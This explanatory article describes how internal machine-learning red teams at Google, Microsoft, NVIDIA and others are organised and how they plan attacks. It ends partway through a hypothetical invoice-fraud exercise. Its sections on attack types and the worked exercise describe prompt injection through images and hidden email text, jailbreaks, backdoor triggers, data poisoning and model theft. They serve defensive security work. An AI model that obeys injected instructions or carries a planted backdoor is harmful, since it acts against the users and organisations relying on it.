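# The roles of an internal machine-learning red team in a security organisation

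## What is a machine-learning red team, and what are its four roles?

A machine-learning (ML) red team is a group of employees who attack their own organisation's AI systems as a real adversary would, so that the organisation can fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Its targets include chatbots, spam filters, fraud detectors and any other product that depends on a trained model. Microsoft, Google, Meta and NVIDIA all had such teams by October 2023, according to Siva Kumar (2023) in *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming*. Most of what the public knows about the work comes from these companies, especially Google and Microsoft.

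*AI red teaming tradecraft*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON 31 in August 2023, gave an ML red team four roles: adversary, sparring partner, data provider and storyteller. The speakers, Thomas Brunner, Daniel Fabian, Sarah Hodkinson and Mikel Rodriguez, worked at Google and at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Much of their vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security, where red teams are much older than language models.

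### Terms from computer security

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The group must demonstrate what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, who are called the *blue team*. According to NIST, the blue team typically defends the organisation over a significant period, in realistic operating conditions, while a neutral "white team" acts as referee. In a company, the blue team is the staff who detect and respond to attacks every day, so they face real intruders at the same time as simulated ones. In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work openly together during an exercise to improve detection.

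A penetration test is usually narrower than a red team's work. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, testers try to get around the security features of an application, system or network, often under specific constraints, and most look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. According to its *red team exercise* entry, a red team targets the organisation's missions or business processes, and the assessment covers the organisation as well as its systems. Suppose a company is worried about its payroll. Penetration testers would examine the payroll application and report the ways into it. A red team would try to get salaries paid into its own account, and if one telephone call to the accounts office achieved that, the team might never touch the application.

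An exercise is one planned simulated attack with a named attacker, a goal and a scope. A classic red team runs exercises against networks, software, staff and buildings, while an ML red team runs them against AI systems, often with the classic team's help.

Either team has to know something about attackers to imitate them. Threat intelligence is collected knowledge of who attackers are, what they want and how they work. It often circulates as a report, which NIST's *threat intelligence report* entry describes as a prose document covering the attackers, the systems and information they target, and their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). NIST's *Tactics Techniques and Procedures* entry treats these as three levels of detail in a description of someone's behaviour. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, a technique is a method of achieving it, and a procedure is the exact sequence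 of steps.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Microsoft that shows all three levels. The testers attacked a model that accepts pictures as well as text. Their tactic was to evade the model's defences. Their technique was prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Their procedure was to write malicious instructions across an image and send it to the model. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers asked in text, but often complied when the instructions were in the picture.

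Red teams can base such descriptions on two catalogues published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The older one, ATT&CK, is a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). Its section on enterprise systems had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The other catalogue, ATLAS, has the same layout and covers attacks on AI systems. It had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques by August 2026, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security vendor Expel. Microsoft's team maps its attacks to both catalogues whenever it can, so that people elsewhere can recognise what it did.

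The two catalogues rest on somewhat different evidence. MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. Some entries record costly crimes, including an attack on a tax authority's face-recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. Others may show only that a red team or security group once demonstrated that an attack was feasible, so a red team choosing methods from ATLAS should check which kind of evidence supports each one. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and a new filter that helps a little with this check by separating emerging techniques from mature ones.

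### Where the teams came from

The term "red team" comes from the military. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) quotes a history by Micah Zenko that traces it to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon used war games and simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate strategic decisions. Red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States, and in a typical game the blue team defended against the red team. Computer security practitioners later adopted the method and the colours.

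Google's classic red team began in 2010 as a "20% project", in which employees pursue ideas outside their regular duties. It grew into a permanent part of security engineering, and its members play attackers ranging from nation states to malicious insiders. In an early post about the team, Google called it a "sparring partner" for the company's defenders, so at least one of the four roles is older than the ML team.

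Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018, building on its existing red-teaming work. Bullwinkel and colleagues recall that the team at first looked mainly for traditional security vulnerabilities and for ways to evade older kinds of ML model. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, companies began to connect language models to tools, databases and private documents. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term "red teaming" before ChatGPT, but it was widespread less than a year later.

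Google described its dedicated AI Red Team in a report by Fabian and Crisp published on 19 July 2023, which SiliconANGLE's *How Google’s AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023) covered the same day. The report gives no founding date for the team and describes a decade in which Google adapted red teaming to newer technologies. The dates 2018 and 2023 therefore do not show that Microsoft was five years ahead of Google.

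### Whole attacks and single attacks

At Google, red teaming means simulating an attack from end to end, with the team playing an attacker who has a specific goal in a specific scenario. Fabian and Crisp distinguish this from adversarial testing, in which people try individual attacks on one component, for example by searching for prompts that make a language model produce something undesirable. Brunner and colleagues class prompting a model for toxic or biased text as adversarial testing, and playing a crime group that coordinates its attacks to get past an ML-based abuse filter as red teaming. Fabian and Crisp think the engineers who build a product should do the adversarial testing themselves, with the red team's simulations supplementing it.

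The distinction matters in practice because an attack that is fairly harmless against a model on its own can be catastrophic once the model is in a product with access to sensitive data. Conversely, some attacks that work in the laboratory conditions common in research fail against a deployed system. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft similarly concluded that a team that attacks only models may find weaknesses that do not exist in the finished product, and will overlook others in the input filters, databases and cloud services around the model.

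Yet Microsoft uses "AI red teaming" for both activities. By October 2024 its team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. The test with writing on a picture would count as adversarial testing at Google, but another of Microsoft's operations was a full attack. The team used prompts in less common languages to discover the system's internal functions, planted instructions that led to a script for running those functions, then ran the script and extracted private user data. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, which falls outside Google's definition because the scenario has no attacker.

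Public usage is looser still. At DEF CON 31, AI companies opened their language models to visitors. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, calls this the first public "red-teaming" event of its kind. More than 2,500 hackers took part, according to Siva Kumar. It was held in the AI Village, the part of the conference where Google's staff presented their own, much stricter definition. After a sequel to the event, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* that they still wanted to know whether companies mostly stick to prompt-based testing or also try the other routes an attacker might take. When a company announces that it has "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell from the word alone whether anyone attempted a whole attack.

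### Six kinds of attack

Fabian and Crisp name six kinds of attack on AI that they consider most relevant and realistic for real adversaries. An outsider can attempt the first three through a model's ordinary inputs.

- In a prompt attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as white lettering in a phishing email that tells an AI mail filter to classify the message as legitimate.
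- Training-data extraction recovers passages that a model memorised in training, and researchers have obtained people's names, addresses and phone numbers in this way even though the data occurred only once in the training set.
- An adversarial example is an input with small changes that produce a badly wrong output, for instance a photograph with a layer of noise that leads a face-matching model to take an unknown person for a celebrity.
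- A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger, as when a student secretly retrains an essay-grading model to give top marks to any essay with the word "Serendipity" in it.
- Data poisoning can have the same effect by way of the training data, and research that Fabian and Crisp cite suggests that control of 0.01% of a dataset may be enough.
- Exfiltration is theft of the model, either by copying its file or by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers.

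Copying a model's file or secretly retraining it requires access inside the company. Poisoning doesn't always, since anyone can publish text on the internet and wait for a developer to collect it. ML red teams work with classic red teams partly because those teams know how to get such access. The authors expect most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats rather than these six.

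The list is three years old and gives little space to agents, AI systems that can use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. ATLAS has since expanded. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single collaborative project, with agents and language models as a main focus.

### The four roles and Google's four goals

On their slide, Brunner and colleagues gave each role a "what" and a "why":

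| Role | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Simulate real-world attackers | Find and close gaps so as to stop real attackers |
| Sparring partner | Test how well the organisation detects attacks and responds to them | Prepare for real attacks |
| Data provider | Collect and maintain data across exercises | Supply qualitative data on how well defences work |
| Storyteller | Build compelling attack narratives | Connect security risk to its effect on the business |

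An attack narrative describes an exercise by following the attacker's path from first step to harm. The roles are uses of the team's work and need not be separate jobs. A single exercise can reveal a gap, give the blue team practice, add to the records and provide the narrative that persuades a manager to pay for a repair.

A month before the talk, Fabian and Crisp had set out four goals for Google's AI Red Team, some of which match the roles. One goal is to assess how simulated attacks affect users and products and to find ways of making both more resilient, which is the adversary's work. Another is to improve detection so that the company notices attacks early, and to let defenders practise for a real one, which closely matches the sparring partner's role. A third is to raise awareness among developers who use AI in their products and people who decide on security spending, which fits the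 storyteller well. Fabian made this link himself in an interview, Help Net Security's *Google’s AI Red Team* (2023), where he credited "engaging stories in the form of attack narratives" with bringing more visibility and investment to ML safety.

The remaining goal is to analyse new AI-based detection and prevention features in Google's core systems and to probe how an attacker might bypass them. None of the four roles is dedicated to this goal. It falls partly under the adversary, who tries to get past filters, and partly under the sparring partner, who measures whether detectors catch an attack. The slide does not separate testing defensive technology from training the people who operate it. That distinction matters more for an ML red team than for a classic one, because the defence under attack may itself be a model.

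Conversely, the data provider role has no counterpart among the goals. Fabian and Crisp do want the team to use its results to improve detection, but none of the four goals involves keeping data from one exercise to the next. Fabian contributed to both lists within a few weeks, so the difference is probably one of emphasis. The need for such records does come up in the July report's lessons, one of which is that the team should apply new techniques to systems it has already tested, because they may uncover weaknesses that earlier exercises missed. Without a record of what the team tried the first time, nobody could tell whether a newly found weakness had been there all along.

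## How does it work with other security teams, and who is on it?

Brunner and colleagues subtitled their DEF CON talk "A team of teams approach". An ML red team relies on the classic red team for access to internal systems, on threat intelligence staff for knowledge of attackers, and on researchers for new methods. How much it needs each depends on its target.

### Which systems need which team

The speakers divided AI systems into three types. An ML API lets other software send data to a model and receive the output, as when a travel website sends hotel reviews to a translation service. Model development covers training a model and everything that goes into it. A product integration is a finished product with a model built in, such as an email program that drafts replies.

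| Type of system | Classic red team | ML red team | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML API | May be enough on its own | Not listed | Not listed |
| Model development | Attacks the infrastructure and supply chain | Takes part in research to anticipate threats | Tries attacks on the models |
| Product integration | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The slide gives no reason why a classic red team may be enough for an ML API. A likely one, from Fabian and Rosenblatt's *How Google Does It* (2026), is that a model in isolation is generally not an attractive target, except to someone who wants to steal it. Most people who attack an API would then be after the accounts and servers around the model, which classic red teams know well. But training-data extraction and model theft by imitation both work through an API, and many classic red teams will never have tried either. A company whose API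 gives access to a valuable model, or to one trained on private data, would be unwise to rely on the classic team alone.

During model development, the classic red team attacks the servers and accounts that developers use, and the supply chain of outside code, data and ready-made models that they build on. The ML red team does research at this stage. Brunner and colleagues advise joining research projects early. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues more broadly that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions before it was approved, so a company that tests only what it has already built misses much of the original purpose.

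Products need all three kinds of work because, in Fabian and Rosenblatt's experience, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is in a product and can act, for instance by reading business documents or unlocking someone's front door.

### Google: two teams under one head

Google keeps its AI Red Team separate from its classic red team, but in 2023 Fabian led both. He told Help Net Security that the key difference between them was expertise. Attacking ML systems takes detailed knowledge of the technology, which had not been the classic team's focus. People who can both break into a network and poison a model are hard to find, so it is easier to pair a hacker with a specialist in attacks on ML.

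Fabian would not discuss real exercises, but he gave a fictional example of how the two teams work together. The classic red team compromises an employee and gets into Google's internal systems. The AI Red Team then uses that access to put a backdoor into a model. The ML specialists might never have reached the model alone, and the hackers might not have known what to do with it.

Google described much the same arrangement in March 2026. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that the two teams regularly collaborate, and point out that real attackers don't care about organisational boundaries. An attacker will use an ordinary software exploit if that is the easiest way to the goal, and a red team imitating one should do the same.

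Several other groups supply the AI Red Team with information. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group contribute knowledge of real attackers. Google DeepMind contributes new research on attacks. The Trust and Safety team contributes results from its own red teaming, which concerns abusive content. Fabian and Crisp named similar sources in 2023, but not Trust and Safety. The connection with that team may be new, or they may have left it out.

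Google has had other groups that another company might call an AI red team. Rodriguez led a combined red and blue team at DeepMind when he spoke at DEF CON. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) describes a programme called ProFair that tested products for fairness. ProFair staff might check, for example, whether an image classifier worked equally well across skin tones. These descriptions come from different years, and Google may have reorganised some of the groups since. But they show that "Google's AI Red Team" is the name of one team with a fairly narrow job, and that other groups at Google do much of what other companies call AI red teaming.

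### Microsoft: one team for security and safety

Microsoft puts more of the work in one place. Siva Kumar, who founded its AI Red Team, first staffed it with cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from around the company who studied whether generative models could cause intended or unintended harm to people. According to Ray, in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024), the two groups joined forces because they realised they would be stronger together. Siva Kumar wanted a "one-stop-shop look" at all the risks of a system before customers received it.

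Bullwinkel and colleagues record that the team concentrated on application security in 2021, and that over the next three years it devoted a growing share of its operations to finding harmful content. Before Microsoft released its new Bing chat in February 2023, dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours probing it.

One practical argument for the merger is that the same technique can serve both kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, usually associated with offensive or illegal text. Siva Kumar reports in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* (2025) that his team has also found jailbreaks that help with security exploits, such as deleting tables from a database. If a company had separate teams for content and security, the content team would have to tell the security team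 about each new jailbreak.

Microsoft's red team leaves much of the work to other teams. Partner teams run the safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that make it easy to compare models. Benchmarks can measure only harms that someone has already defined, and the red team's job is to find new ones. The red team passes the issues it finds to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which works out how serious each threat is, and product teams develop the fixes. The red team is also separate from the people who build the technology.

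Neither company's account compares the results of the two arrangements, so the choice between them has to rely on reasoning about their strengths and weaknesses. Microsoft's makes it easier to see all of a product's risks together, while Google's lets a small team concentrate on attackers but requires more coordination with neighbouring teams.

### NVIDIA, Meta and Salesforce

NVIDIA formed its AI red team from offensive security professionals and data scientists and placed it under information security. NVIDIA divides an assessment into four parts and says different teams could do them. Existing offensive security staff can do the reconnaissance and look for technical vulnerabilities, ML researchers can look for weaknesses in the model, and responsible-AI staff can examine harm and abuse. NVIDIA prefers to have these skills on the same team or adjacent ones because people learn from each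 other. For example, its hackers have contributed to academic papers, and its data scientists have received CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

By the time NVIDIA published a later post, *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, it had both an "AI red team" and an "LLM (large language model) red team". Both teams check models and infrastructure before release. The post also separates security red teaming from content-based red teaming by the expertise each requires. Someone with a traditional security background has to judge what an attacker could do with a stolen model, whereas ethics or legal staff may have to judge the effect of an offensive answer or of a promise a chatbot makes on its owner's behalf.

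Meta's red teamers for Llama 3, a 2024 language model, belonged to its GenAI Trust & Safety group, according to the speaker biographies in InfoconDB's *Taming the Beast*. At Salesforce, a business software company, the Responsible AI & Technology team does the red teaming. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* explains that most users are legitimate employees of the company's customers and are unlikely to attack the system. A typical worry is that someone mistypes a company's name and gets a misleading answer, or asks for a list of likely sneaker buyers and gets one sorted by age and gender. Salesforce also tests for deliberate attacks, but with users like these it makes sense for people who study accidental harm to do the work.

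### An old flaw in a new product

A team of ML specialists could miss the flaw in one of Microsoft's cases. The target was an application that used generative AI to process video, and it contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. That version was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider trick a server into making requests that can reach parts of the internal network the outsider can't contact directly.

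Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the team attacked the application. The team scanned the services the application used, made a malicious video playlist file, sent it to the application, and watched the responses for details of internal resources. An attacker might have been able to reach those resources and gain greater privileges. The owners updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

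The AI model played no part in this flaw. Three months of prompting it would have revealed nothing about the problem, while a classic red team might have found it in the first scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite work by Weiss and others showing that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by using the lengths of the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time). That attack didn't exploit a weakness in the model either, and the remedy was to transmit the answers more securely.

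It is harder to say how often such flaws turn up. Siva Kumar asserts that "traditional security exploits still rule", but neither he nor his colleagues say what share of their findings were of this kind, and Microsoft chose which cases to publish. This one case shows that an ML red team without traditional security skills can miss a serious flaw, but it can't show that most serious flaws are of this kind.

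### One discipline or two?

If classic skills matter so much, perhaps ML red teaming should not be a separate field. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) comes close to saying so. It describes AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, its name for the classic kind. The researchers work mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, several of them at its Software Engineering Institute, which the US government funds.

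Their main argument is that a red team's job is to imitate attackers, which it fails to do if it attacks only the models or only the ordinary software. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will go for the weakest point, whether or not it counts as AI. Testing each part separately is not enough, since parts that are secure by themselves can be vulnerable in combination.

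They also argue that extending classic red teaming to AI should be faster and cheaper than starting again. Classic red teams have spent decades developing rules of engagement, ways of describing likely attackers, procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities, and large collections of tools. These teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

Sinha and colleagues use a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on classic red teaming as evidence that the two fields are separate. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the classic papers did. But no AI paper reported planning the engagement with the host organisation, scanning for targets, or analysing or exploiting ordinary vulnerabilities. The review compared publications, though, and company teams may already be less divided, since Microsoft's FFmpeg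 case included both scanning and exploiting ordinary software.

Sinha and colleagues don't think classic teams could simply take over. A small code change often fixes an ordinary flaw, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for image classifiers for over ten years and have made little progress against them. Models also fail in ways nobody predicted, and the cause is often hard to find. Security engineers have some experience with permanent flaws such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, which they manage by blocking specific known attacks and adding further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI, with systems designed to stay safe even when the model fails.

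The opposite view is that AI is fundamentally different from other software, so its red teams should concentrate on problems unique to AI. Some supporters want separate centres to coordinate disclosure of AI vulnerabilities, and separate bug bounty schemes. Some fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young, fast-changing field.

In August 2023, Microsoft listed several ways AI red teaming differs from traditional red teaming, including that its team considers ordinary users as well as attackers. A classic attack generally gives the same result each time, but a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next attempt, so the team has to keep trying. AI applications also change more often, and each change may require another round of testing.

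Siva Kumar's history of the team describes a more dramatic case. When the team got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, its tools, processes and list of known failures stopped working, and it "had to start all over again". This supports the claim that AI needs its own methods. But the team had already specialised in AI for four years, and that had not prepared it for GPT-4.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems are different in kind, their vulnerabilities are not, because attackers still take the easiest path. That is persuasive where there is an attacker, but much less so when a chatbot gives bad advice to a grieving person, since there is no adversary to imitate. They put such harms beyond the scope of typical cybersecurity and recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the two meanings of "AI red teaming".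 The case for close integration with classic red teaming is strong for a team that simulates attackers, as Google's does, but classic methods cover only part of the job for a team that also looks for harm to ordinary users, as Microsoft's does.

None of this requires a single department. Sinha and colleagues would accept a classic team with added AI expertise or an AI team with added security expertise. Google's two teams under one head could also satisfy them if they actually plan and carry out attacks together.

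### Skills and recruitment

Brunner and colleagues listed three things an ML red team needs: expertise in machine learning, an attacker's mindset, and ML deployed in production. The first two are qualities to look for in a candidate, while the third is needed so that the team has a real product to attack.

The speakers came from different backgrounds. Fabian had been a classic red teamer and penetration tester, and Brunner had researched attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. Rodriguez had helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense. Hodkinson managed programmes in AI safety and security and was interested in how people misuse AI systems.

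Google's account of how much ML a red teamer must know has changed somewhat. Fabian told Help Net Security in 2023 that attacks on ML systems required "a very deep and detailed understanding" of the technology. In 2026 he and Rosenblatt called the attacker's mindset the most critical asset and reassured classic red teams that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a PhD. They compared attacking AI to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different attacks, since putting a backdoor into a model is still specialist work but anyone who can write a misleading email can attempt a prompt injection.

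Microsoft's experience supports this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as, and sometimes better than, mathematical ones, which calculate how to alter an input to produce a chosen output. The mathematical techniques usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow. When Siva Kumar's team searched Reddit, Discord and other places where people exchange jailbreaks, it found many copies of "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak in ordinary English, but none of the computer-generated strings that attract so much academic attention.

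Amanda Minnich, who works on Microsoft's team, described to Tech Brew an attack that relied more on imagination than on mathematics. The target was a Microsoft partner's ML system, and she had only one block of code from which to work out an attack. She tried to confuse the system with a single image and then with several. She then played it the same sequence of images on a loop, as burglars in films replace a live camera feed with an old recording, and gained control of it.

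Team members can specialise after they join. At Microsoft in 2022, a security specialist might look for flaws in open-source software while a researcher tested whether the model would leak private information or let someone steal it. Engineers then built tools to help guard against the common attacks. In a planning guide, Microsoft recommends that organisations assign experts to the harms they know best, and decide before each new round of testing whether to swap assignments. Someone new to an assignment may notice something the last person had stopped seeing, but will need time to learn the product. Microsoft also suggests recruiting ordinary users who had no part in developing the system, because people with an attacker's mindset may overlook how it fails everyone else.

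Experienced people are scarce, and large companies compete for them. In June 2026 Meta's AI division hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, and other members of its staff, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI made automated red-teaming tools for other businesses, and Meta wanted to strengthen its security around agents.

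### Subject experts, languages and outside help

A red teamer may get a model to explain how to culture a dangerous microbe but not know whether the explanation is right. Microsoft's team often uses another language model to judge answers, which works well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in several operations they had to ask specialists. Their team has included a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, according to Ray. Siva Kumar also mentions experts in bioweapons and social psychology, as well as military veterans, people who never finished college and people who have been in prison.

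Languages matter for a similar reason. The team's members speak 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, and 95% of them speak more than one. This helps partly because a sentence that is harmless in one culture may be an insult in another. It also matters for security, since Microsoft's theft of private user data, described in the previous section, began with prompts in less common languages.

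Safety training in one language can carry over to others. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although the later stage of training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, had been in English only. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks transferred "surprisingly well" to the other three languages. But all three have a great deal of text online, and the result may not hold for languages with much less.

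Microsoft's red team covers seventeen languages, which leaves out most of the world's. In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One part of EXTRA is a set of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents for research on AI safety and security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that the money comes without conditions. The other part is a network of outside specialists who can join the red team's operations that need knowledge of a particular language, region or type of attack. Microsoft was still building this network when it made the announcement, so it is too early to judge whether the specialists will find anything the internal team would have missed.

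Outside experts don't necessarily make the work more open. IEEE Spectrum reports that AI developers tend to hire them as contractors, require them to sign nondisclosure agreements, and describe the results publicly only in broad terms. Zenko, the historian of red teams whom Fabian and Crisp quote, wants companies to have independent validation as well as multidisciplinary teams. The university half of EXTRA comes closer to that independence, because Microsoft says it will not direct the research, whereas the specialists in the other half will take part in Microsoft's own operations.

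### Time and strain

Red-team projects at Google and Microsoft typically lasted between six weeks and three months in 2022, according to Tech Brew. Neither company would say what share of its products it red-teamed. The figures predate ChatGPT and may no longer hold. Microsoft's team completed more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. At six weeks each, these would have taken over nine years if run one after another, so the team must have run several at once, made them shorter, or both. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the number of new products made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates attack prompts, sends them and scores the answers.

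The work can also be unpleasant. People who test a model for violent or abusive content have to read or look at what it produces, and Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to the one content moderators face. They recommend limiting red teamers' exposure and providing recovery services. Microsoft's team advises letting staff step away when they need to and giving them mental health support. Salesforce gives employees free access to licensed clinicians through an outside provider, and some employees can also talk to an advocate on a confidential line.

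Exposure to harmful content is hard to limit very far. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe only a person can judge whether an answer would make people uncomfortable, so somebody has to see it. A sensible compromise is to let software handle the obvious cases, such as plain hate speech, and have people review only the doubtful ones.

### Organisations too small for a dedicated team

Most organisations can't hire a neuroscientist and speakers of 17 languages. The DEF CON division suggests that a small company has more to test than it may assume, even if it trains no models of its own. A firm that buys access to a language model and connects it to its customer records has made a product integration, the type of system that needs every kind of work on the slide.

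An organisation can start with the people it already has. Fabian and Crisp consider classic red teams a good starting point, though they warn that attacks on AI quickly become complex enough to benefit from a specialist. NVIDIA's four-part division is useful here because it works without a dedicated team. A security engineer can take on reconnaissance and technical vulnerabilities, and whoever knows most about ML can take on the model. If nobody at the company works on responsible AI, someone from customer support may be the best person to imagine how users could be harmed.

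NVIDIA also suggests tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an incident without attacking anything. In one of its scenarios, someone has left a company's models in publicly accessible storage, and an intruder has changed the files. The participants have to work out who is responsible for the models and whether that person would notice the change. The exercise takes an afternoon and can reveal that nobody is clearly responsible for the models, or that a change would go unnoticed, before the company pays for any technical work.

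Free tools such as PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak can do some of the adversarial testing. Garak tests a language model for more than 120 categories of vulnerability. The tools' results are easy to misread. NVIDIA cautions that a low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model is secure, because its developers may have trained it to resist the benchmark's prompts.

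A company that wants a wider range of ideas can copy methods from Salesforce, which has held hackathons where employees attack a model together for a set period. Salesforce also uses bug bounties, which pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, and has hired outside experts to attack two of its AI systems. Hiring experts is the most expensive of these options, so a small firm could reserve it for the one product in which a model can access private data or spend money.

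## How does it simulate a real attacker?

An ML red team begins an exercise by writing a scenario. Brunner and colleagues' slides list three questions for this step: who is the attacker, what are their goals, and what capabilities do they have? A team of specialists that skipped these questions could easily choose the most impressive attack it knew. Brunner and colleagues also assume that attackers "act rationally and economically", so a simulated gang shouldn't spend three months on one method if a well-planned phone call would earn more.

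Suppose a company uses an ML model to check incoming invoices for fraud, and its ML red team wants to know whether criminals could get fake invoices approved. This hypothetical exercise follows the outline of Fabian's fictional example, in which a classic intrusion leads to a backdoored model.

### Choosing the attacker

Google's team bases its scenarios on threat intelligence where it can. Fabian told Help Net Security in 2023 that intelligence about attacks on AI was "still a bit scarce", so the team also relied on its own expectations of what attackers might target.

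Invoice fraud is an old crime, so the attacker here is an ordinary fraud gang that wants the company to approve invoices for goods that nobody delivered. The gang can write convincing emails and buy stolen passwords, and one member knows some machine learning. It has nobody inside the company and no copy of the model. These limits matter as much as the abilities, because if the red team borrowed a colleague's copy of the model, it would be simulating a dishonest employee, and the company might conclude that outsiders could do things they can't.

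Microsoft's team describes each attack under five headings: the system, the actor, the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the weakness, and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that summarises a user's emails (the system). A scammer (the actor) sends an email containing a hidden prompt injection (the technique). The assistant can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from the text it is summarising (the weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

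### Working back from the harm

Although impact comes last in that description, Microsoft's team starts its planning with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that starting from possible harms and working out how an attacker could cause them is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attacks. To identify the harms, they ask what the system can do and where people will use it.

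Knowing a system's abilities can rule out whole categories of attack. Large language models can often read instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into an apparently meaningless string of characters. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing it with encoded instructions would probably waste time. Improvements can also create weaknesses. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. The potential harm also depends on where people use the system. The same language model could help someone write a short story or summarise patients' medical records, and a mistake in the records could do far more damage.

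In the invoice exercise, the harm is a payment to the gang. Working back from it gives several paths:

- The gang persuades a clerk to approve an invoice by hand.
- It changes the bank details of a real supplier.
- It sends varied fake invoices until the model passes one.
- It changes the model so that it passes any invoice with a certain feature.

A rational gang would try the easiest attacks first, and so should a red team. Attacking the model itself makes sense once the company has tested the others, or if the company relies on the model to catch what its clerks miss. A gang would want to backdoor the model because it could exploit the same flaw repeatedly. A clerk who has approved one fake invoice may be more careful with the next, but a backdoored model would keep approving invoices that contain the trigger until somebody noticed.

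### Adapting published research

A classic red team that spots a potential flaw can usually start trying to exploit it right away. According to Fabian, ML exercises often need more research first, because somebody has to work out how a theoretical attack applies to a real product. Fabian and Crisp count this research among the main responsibilities of Google's team. Its members compare new papers with the places where Google is adding AI, which helps them separate practical attacks from those still too theoretical.

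In Fabian and Crisp's example, a social network uses a model to block unsafe photographs. A published method can alter a photograph so that a model misclassifies it, but the method requires access to the model, which the attacker doesn't have. The attacker therefore alters photographs to fool a substitute model and tries several on the social network until one gets through. This can work because attacks transfer reasonably well from one model to another.

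The invoice exercise is based on research on data poisoning. In a second version of Fabian and Crisp's essay-grading example, the student inserts "Serendipity" into all the training essays with the best grades instead of retraining the model. The example assumes that the student has access to the essays. An ML red team can't assume this, so it has to find out where the company keeps its old invoices, who can edit them, how often the model is retrained and whether anybody checks the data beforehand. Most of the work in the exercise would probably go into these questions, although none of them is about machine learning in the narrow sense.

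### The invoice exercise, stage by stage

| Stage | Hour | Event | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takeover of a staff account | Classic red team |
| 2 | 6 | Access to the invoice records that train the model | Classic red team, with advice from the ML red team |
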